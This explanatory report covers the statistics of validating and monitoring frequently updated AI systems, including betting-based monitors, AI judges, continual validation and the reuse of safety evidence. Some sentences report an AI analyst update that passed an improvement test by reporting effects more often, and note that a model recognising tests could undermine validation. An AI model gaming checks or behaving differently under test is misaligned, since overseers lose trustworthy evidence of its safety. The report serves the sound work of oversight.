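Suppose the billing company runs 1,000 conversations for each new version and an expert takes ten minutes to mark each one. Marking takes 167 hours per version, or about 670 hours for four versions, which would occupy two to three people full time for seven 40-hour weeks. If an automatic judge marks most of the conversations, the company needs far fewer hours, but it then has to check the judge. It could also use the smaller test, which requires 119 conversations with no serious failure and takes about 20 hours to mark, but many good upgrades would fail a test that small.

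Formal compliance costs more. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that complying with the Act costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A provider that had to spend the whole amount on each of four versions would pay about €95,000 to €162,000 in seven weeks. Repeating an assessment should cost less than full compliance, since much of the documentation carries over, but how much less depends on how many tests the provider can safely leave out.

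Frequent releases also give bad versions more chances to pass. At Google's autumn pace, a company would test about 30 versions a year. If three of them had failure rates just over the limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one passed.

The company can skip versions, which is often sensible for a service that already works, but waiting can also harm customers. Suppose the current assistant fails seriously in 2% of 10,000 daily conversations, and the new version will fail in either 1% or 4%. Delaying the better version for a two-week validation would allow 1,400 serious failures that it would have prevented. Releasing the worse version immediately and discovering the problem after two weeks would cause 2,800 extra failures. Immediate release would therefore lead to fewer serious failures on average if the chance of getting the worse version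 is below one in three.

That comparison treats every serious failure alike and assumes the company will discover the problem within two weeks. If the new version might cause irreversible harm, the company should finish the tests first, however many newer models appear in the meantime.

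## Monitoring and reusing earlier evidence

Few companies can afford a full validation every time something might have changed. Zhao suggests light monitoring while a service is in use, with fuller test campaigns after material changes. For the billing assistant, an expert could check a small random sample of real conversations for serious failures every day, and the company could investigate when the failure rate seems to have risen. The difficulty is detecting a real rise quickly without raising false alarms when the rate varies by chance.

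### Why daily checks cause false alarms

When nothing has changed, a significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm on each run. If the company runs it on a fresh sample every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Adding each day's results to the earlier ones and testing the growing total reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an AI system that decides after a 14-day experiment whether to launch a new product feature. The target was to launch useless features at most 5% of the time. When a proposed update checked the data every day instead of only at the end, the rate rose to 17%.

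Statisticians avoid this with a test based on betting, which stays valid no matter when someone checks it or stops. For the billing assistant, suppose the validated failure rate is 1% and the company wants to detect a rise to 3%.

1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%.
2. After each marked conversation, the company multiplies the wealth by 3%/1%, or 3, if there was a serious failure, and by 97%/99%, or about 0.98, if there was none.
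3. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99), which is exactly 1. The game is fair. At lower rates the gambler loses on average.
4. The company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

A running measure of evidence called an e-process can keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% over the whole life of the service. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that staff can check an e-process after every prediction, at the end of a shift or after an unusual event without causing more false alarms.

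### How long it takes to notice a rise

If the rate rises to 3%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.03 × log 3 + 0.97 × log(0.97/0.99), or about 0.0132, per marked conversation. Dividing log 20, which is about 3, by this growth rate gives roughly 228 conversations for the wealth to reach 20, but the true average is closer to 260 because the wealth triples at each failure and usually overshoots 20. If the expert marks 20 conversations a day, that takes about 13 days.

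*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses the same division to estimate a detection time of about 67 steps in a simpler example. It also proves that when a model gives only a range for each probability, such as "at most 1%", for any valid monitor there is a betting monitor that raises its first alarm no later.

The 13-day figure applies only if the wealth is 1 when the failure rate begins to rise. But a gambler who bets against a good service loses money. After 100 days at a failure rate of 1%, the wealth would typically be about a hundred-millionth, and winning it back after a rise would take about another 70 days. The usual remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the test then disregards earlier losses and no longer has its lifetime guarantee.

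The company would then notice the rise after about 190 marked conversations on average, but it would also get a false alarm about once every 2,800 marked conversations, or every four and a half months at 20 a day. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for credit models that a bank checks monthly. At the 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

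The table uses the version with resets. It assumes that the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and that an expert needs ten minutes to mark one. The last column counts the serious failures beyond those that would have occurred at the old rate.

| Conversations marked a day | Expert hours a day | Average time to notice | Extra serious failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 9 days | 1,900 |
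| 100 | 17 | 2 days | 370 |
| 500 | 83 | 9 hours | 75 |

Faster detection reduces the harm but takes a lot of expert time. Monitoring is close to useless for rare failures. If the assistant begins to disclose private information in three conversations per 100,000 instead of one, the same calculation shows that detecting the change would require about 230,000 marked conversations, which would take more than 30 years at 20 a day.

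### Scarce labels and unreliable monitors

An AI judge can score every conversation cheaply, and the company can use the expert's few verdicts to correct it. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) builds a betting test on this idea. Each expert verdict gives one estimate of the failure rate:

*Z* = μ + (*Y* − *m*)/*r*

Here μ is the judge's average score over all conversations, *m* is its score for this conversation, and *Y* is the expert's verdict, with 1 for a failure and 0 for no failure. The term *r* is how likely the company was to pick this conversation, relative to picking at random.

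Suppose the judge scores each conversation 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and marks 2% of them as failures. When the expert agrees with the judge, *Z* is 0.02. When the expert finds a failure that the judge missed, *Z* is 1.02. If the company picks conversations of that type five times as often as at random, because it expects the judge to make more mistakes on them, *Z* is only 0.22 for a missed failure. Smaller jumps mean less noise, so the company needs fewer labels. The corrections cancel the judge's bias on average, so a poor judge slows the test but doesn't invalidate it, as long as the expert is right.

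Without such corrections, a judge's mistakes can keep the monitor from detecting a rise in failures. If the judge catches only 60% of serious failures, a rise from 1% to 3% looks like a rise from 0.6% to 1.8%. At that rate, the gambler who bets on 3% slowly loses money, so the wealth may never reach 20 unless the company resets it. If the company knows how often the judge normally flags failures and bets on a rise from 0.6% to 1.8% instead, the simple estimate of the delay is 382 conversations, compared with 228 for a perfect judge.

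A second AI judge does not solve this because, as Zhao notes, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. The company therefore needs reference cases that experts have checked, but how many it needs for each kind of request is still an open question.

Breeden lists three other weaknesses of human reviewers: their attention declines during a long watch, they are more likely to miss rare events, and they come to rely on automated answers. A good assistant makes all three worse, because the reviewer reads one acceptable conversation after another. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of serious failures in the first week but only 30% some months later. If the true failure rate has tripled from 1% to 3%, they will report 0.9% both times. The company can measure the share that reviewers catch by mixing known failures into their work, which also means they see failures more often.

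### Admitting a stream of new versions

A monitor tracks one version of a model. A company that releases new versions in quick succession also has to control the risk that a bad one eventually passes its release test. Sun and colleagues propose a method for this, which they call continual validation. They developed it for "AI analysts", systems that analyse data and make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to launch a product feature.

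The goal is to limit false positives, such as launching a feature that does nothing. A single update can change the false positive rate drastically. In an earlier experiment, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 in one such system raised it from 8.2% to 78%.

Continual validation admits each new version as follows:

1. The developer, who may be a person or an AI, proposes an update, and the validator freezes the new version.
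2. The validator simulates new datasets in which the correct answer is always no. It does this for many scenarios, for instance with different sample sizes and dropout rates.
3. It runs the new version and a standard statistical analysis on the same datasets, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's false-positive rate in each scenario.
4. It admits the version only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Otherwise the old version stays in use.
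5. For each further update, it demands more confidence. The permitted chance of error for update number *r* is proportional to 1/*r*².

The sum of 1/*r*² is finite even over infinitely many updates, so the permitted chances of error add up to a fixed total. Sun and colleagues set this total at 0.5%. The probability of ever admitting a version with a false-positive rate above 4.52% in a tested scenario is then at most 0.5%, regardless of how many updates are proposed or how they use earlier feedback. Even including that 0.5% risk, each later decision in those scenarios has at most a 5% chance of being a false positive.

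### How continual validation compared with other methods

The researchers tried the method on two analysts. One decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product, which is known as bioequivalence. The other is the system for product experiments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each method 20 times. They compared continual validation with four alternatives:

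- No validation admits every update.
- A static benchmark tests every update on the same stored cases.
- An improvement test admits an update if it detects more real effects than the current version.
- Learn then Test checks a fixed list of configurations once, before the first update.

The table shows the share of runs in which each method admitted a version with a false-positive rate above 5%. Power is the share of real effects that the final version detected, relative to an ideal procedure given each version's error rate. A dash means the researchers give no figure in their main results.

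| Method | Bioequivalence: runs with a bad version | Bioequivalence: relative power | Product tests: runs with a bad version | Product tests: relative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 100% | – | 60% | – |
| Improvement test | 100% | – | 95% | – |
| Static benchmark | 20% | – | 0% | 98% |
| Learn then Test | 0% | 52% | 0% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 82% | 0% | 96% |

The improvement test did so badly because an analyst can detect more real effects just by reporting effects more often. One version that passed had a false-positive rate of 81.7%. The static benchmark worked for the product experiments, where its stored cases happened to cover every scenario in which an update went seriously wrong, but they did not do so for bioequivalence. Learn then Test was safe but could not admit decision rules that the developer invented later. One such rule, devised after continual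 validation rejected the update with daily checks, allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence.

The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validator simulates. In the bioequivalence example, the admitted versions stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 other scenarios, and the highest rate was 5.8%. The method also assumes that a version can't tell simulated studies from real ones, which may not hold if the model can recognize when it is being tested.

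Both analysts were also unusually easy to test. A language model planned the work, but fixed tools calculated the result, so the researchers could evaluate the decision rules without running the language model. The billing assistant writes free text, so the company would have to run and mark every test conversation.

A shrinking error allowance still works here, because it requires only a valid upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a version whose failure rate is above its 2.5% limit. Its first upgrade would need 138 clean conversations instead of 119, the tenth 320 and the thirtieth 407. These increases are modest for covering an unlimited number of upgrades, although the company needs fresh conversations each time, and good versions will fail such strict tests more often. Larger tests that allow a few failures would reject fewer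 good versions.

### What the failure record has to contain

Continual validation does not count an old version's good record as evidence for the new one. Engineers who assess self-driving cars have studied when counting it is justified, because they can't repeat hundreds of millions of miles of driving after every software update.

The record has to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior belief, to examine what happens if the log counts failures without recording which kind each one was.

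The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after a single failure it can matter enormously. In one case, an assessor who ignores the kind of failure needs about ten billion further failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes it into account needs about ten trillion. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way, no number of failure-free decisions is enough.

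The same applies to the billing assistant. Suppose the assessors believe that a good version might occasionally give wrong advice but would almost never disclose another customer's address. One disclosure is then strong evidence that this version is not a good one. If the log records only "one serious failure", readers can't tell which kind of failure occurred, and the lost confidence looks easier to regain than it is.

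Salako and Muhammad stress that their results apply only between significant updates. For changes of version, they point to a series of earlier studies.

### When an old version's record counts for a new one

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how far a new version of a self-driving car must be driven when the old version has a clean record. They required 95% confidence that the car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, who causes about one per 92 million miles. With no prior belief, this takes 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver, it takes 69 million.

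Suppose version A has driven those 69 million miles and the company replaces it with version B. The further miles that B needs depend on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles of driving. With a doubt of 20%, B needs far more driving than A did, because the assessor has strong evidence about how A was built but knows B only by comparison with A.

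Their formula gives similar results for the billing assistant. As in the earlier example, suppose the assessor is 75% confident that the old version's failure rate is 0.5% or lower, and the old version has passed the 91 clean conversations this requires. If the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs 58 clean conversations. At 80% confidence it needs 124, which is more than the 119 it would need with no earlier evidence, so the company may as well test the new version from scratch.

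In this calculation, more clean driving by A reduces confidence in B beyond a certain point. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that this happens because the assessor has said only that B is probably no worse than A. If A turns out to be almost perfect, B is more likely to be worse, because an almost perfect system is hard to match.

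The problem disappears under a stronger condition called unconditional improvement, which requires that B is probably no worse than A, however good A is. This is plausible if B consists of A plus an independent safety device that can only prevent accidents, because B then fails only in situations where A would have failed too. Under this condition, more failure-free operation of A always raises confidence in B, but only up to a ceiling. Before B is tested, confidence in it cannot exceed the confidence that it is no worse than A.

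For the billing assistant, a new filter that hands doubtful conversations to a human could meet this condition, provided that a handover never counts as a serious failure. If the assessor is 90% confident in the improvement and the old version has a very long clean record, about 37 clean conversations would be enough for the new version. A new language model does not meet the condition, because it may be better on average and still fail in disputes that the old model handled well. The company would need other evidence before it could count the old model's record in the new one's favour.

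### Using early operation to justify wider use

A company can also use evidence from a small release to support a larger one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the problem behind this approach, which is that developers can remove their remaining uncertainty about a car's safety only by deploying it at scale, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy it.

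Strigini (2025) illustrates the value of early operation with an example. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident once in ten million flights, but 10% are much worse and have one in every hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it because the model might be a bad one. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the model is very unlikely to be a bad one, and the risk is down to about 1.5 in ten million. But somebody has to take the early flights, and the chance of an accident in the first hundred is about 6%.

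Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turned this into a rule for how fast to expand operation in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. The assessor first states a prior confidence that the system is free of dangerous faults. The rule then gives how much longer the system can be expected to run without an accident, at a chosen confidence level, as a multiple of its past accident-free operation. For 95% confidence, a prior of 82% supports future operation equal to the past amount, and a prior of 92% supports five times that amount. Supporting a hundred times that amount requires a prior of about 95%, so the early operation adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence.

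The rule could apply to one kind of failure, even though the billing assistant as a whole has faults. Suppose the company is 92% confident that its access controls make it impossible for the assistant to disclose another customer's data. After 1,000 pilot conversations without a disclosure, it could allow 5,000 more, then 30,000, then 180,000. Each stage has at most a 5% risk of a disclosure. The total risk across all stages is at most 8%, because the company is 92% confident that a disclosure is impossible.

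Faster growth uses up this allowance sooner because more vehicles are on the road. With a fixed number of vehicles and a multiple of five, one clean year supports five more years. If the fleet grows at a steady rate from the start, one clean year supports only about another year and five months. In one example, a manufacturer runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the supported period to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

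Companies already expand in stages. Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes the same approach for restrictions on use, which an operator can relax as confidence grows.

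The mathematics assumes that neither the system nor its use changes between stages, which is rarely true of a service whose provider updates the model every few weeks. Early users may also differ from later ones. If the company invites volunteers who are comfortable with chatbots, their conversations provide little evidence of how the system will handle confused or angry customers. In the model of Bishop and colleagues, a single accident removes all confidence in future safety. They consider this reasonable early on, when a safe system should have no accidents, but not for a large fleet, which will eventually have one even if its cars are acceptably safe.

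### Repeating validation at each site

In 2023, Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing external validation of medical AI models with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals, rather than rely on one study at other hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues gave much of the reasoning the same year, arguing that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all, because its performance varies between places and over time.

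Later work on Epic's second sepsis model supports the proposal's call for local validation, because two health systems needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of cases. There is less support for repeating the validation. The study measured how well the model performed, not whether hospitals that repeat their validation treat patients better than those that don't.

Small hospitals would also struggle to get a clear answer. If a hospital has 50 sepsis cases in a quarter and the model catches 60% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. A fall to 50% could easily go unnoticed for several quarters. Hospitals could pool their results, but pooling hides the local differences that the proposal is meant to reveal.

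A model's alerts also become harder to judge once staff act on them. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with cars, where braking without a crash doesn't show that the braking was necessary. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient stays well, the antibiotics may have prevented sepsis, or the alert may have been false. A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model for a while without showing staff its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did, but the alerts can't help patients during that time.
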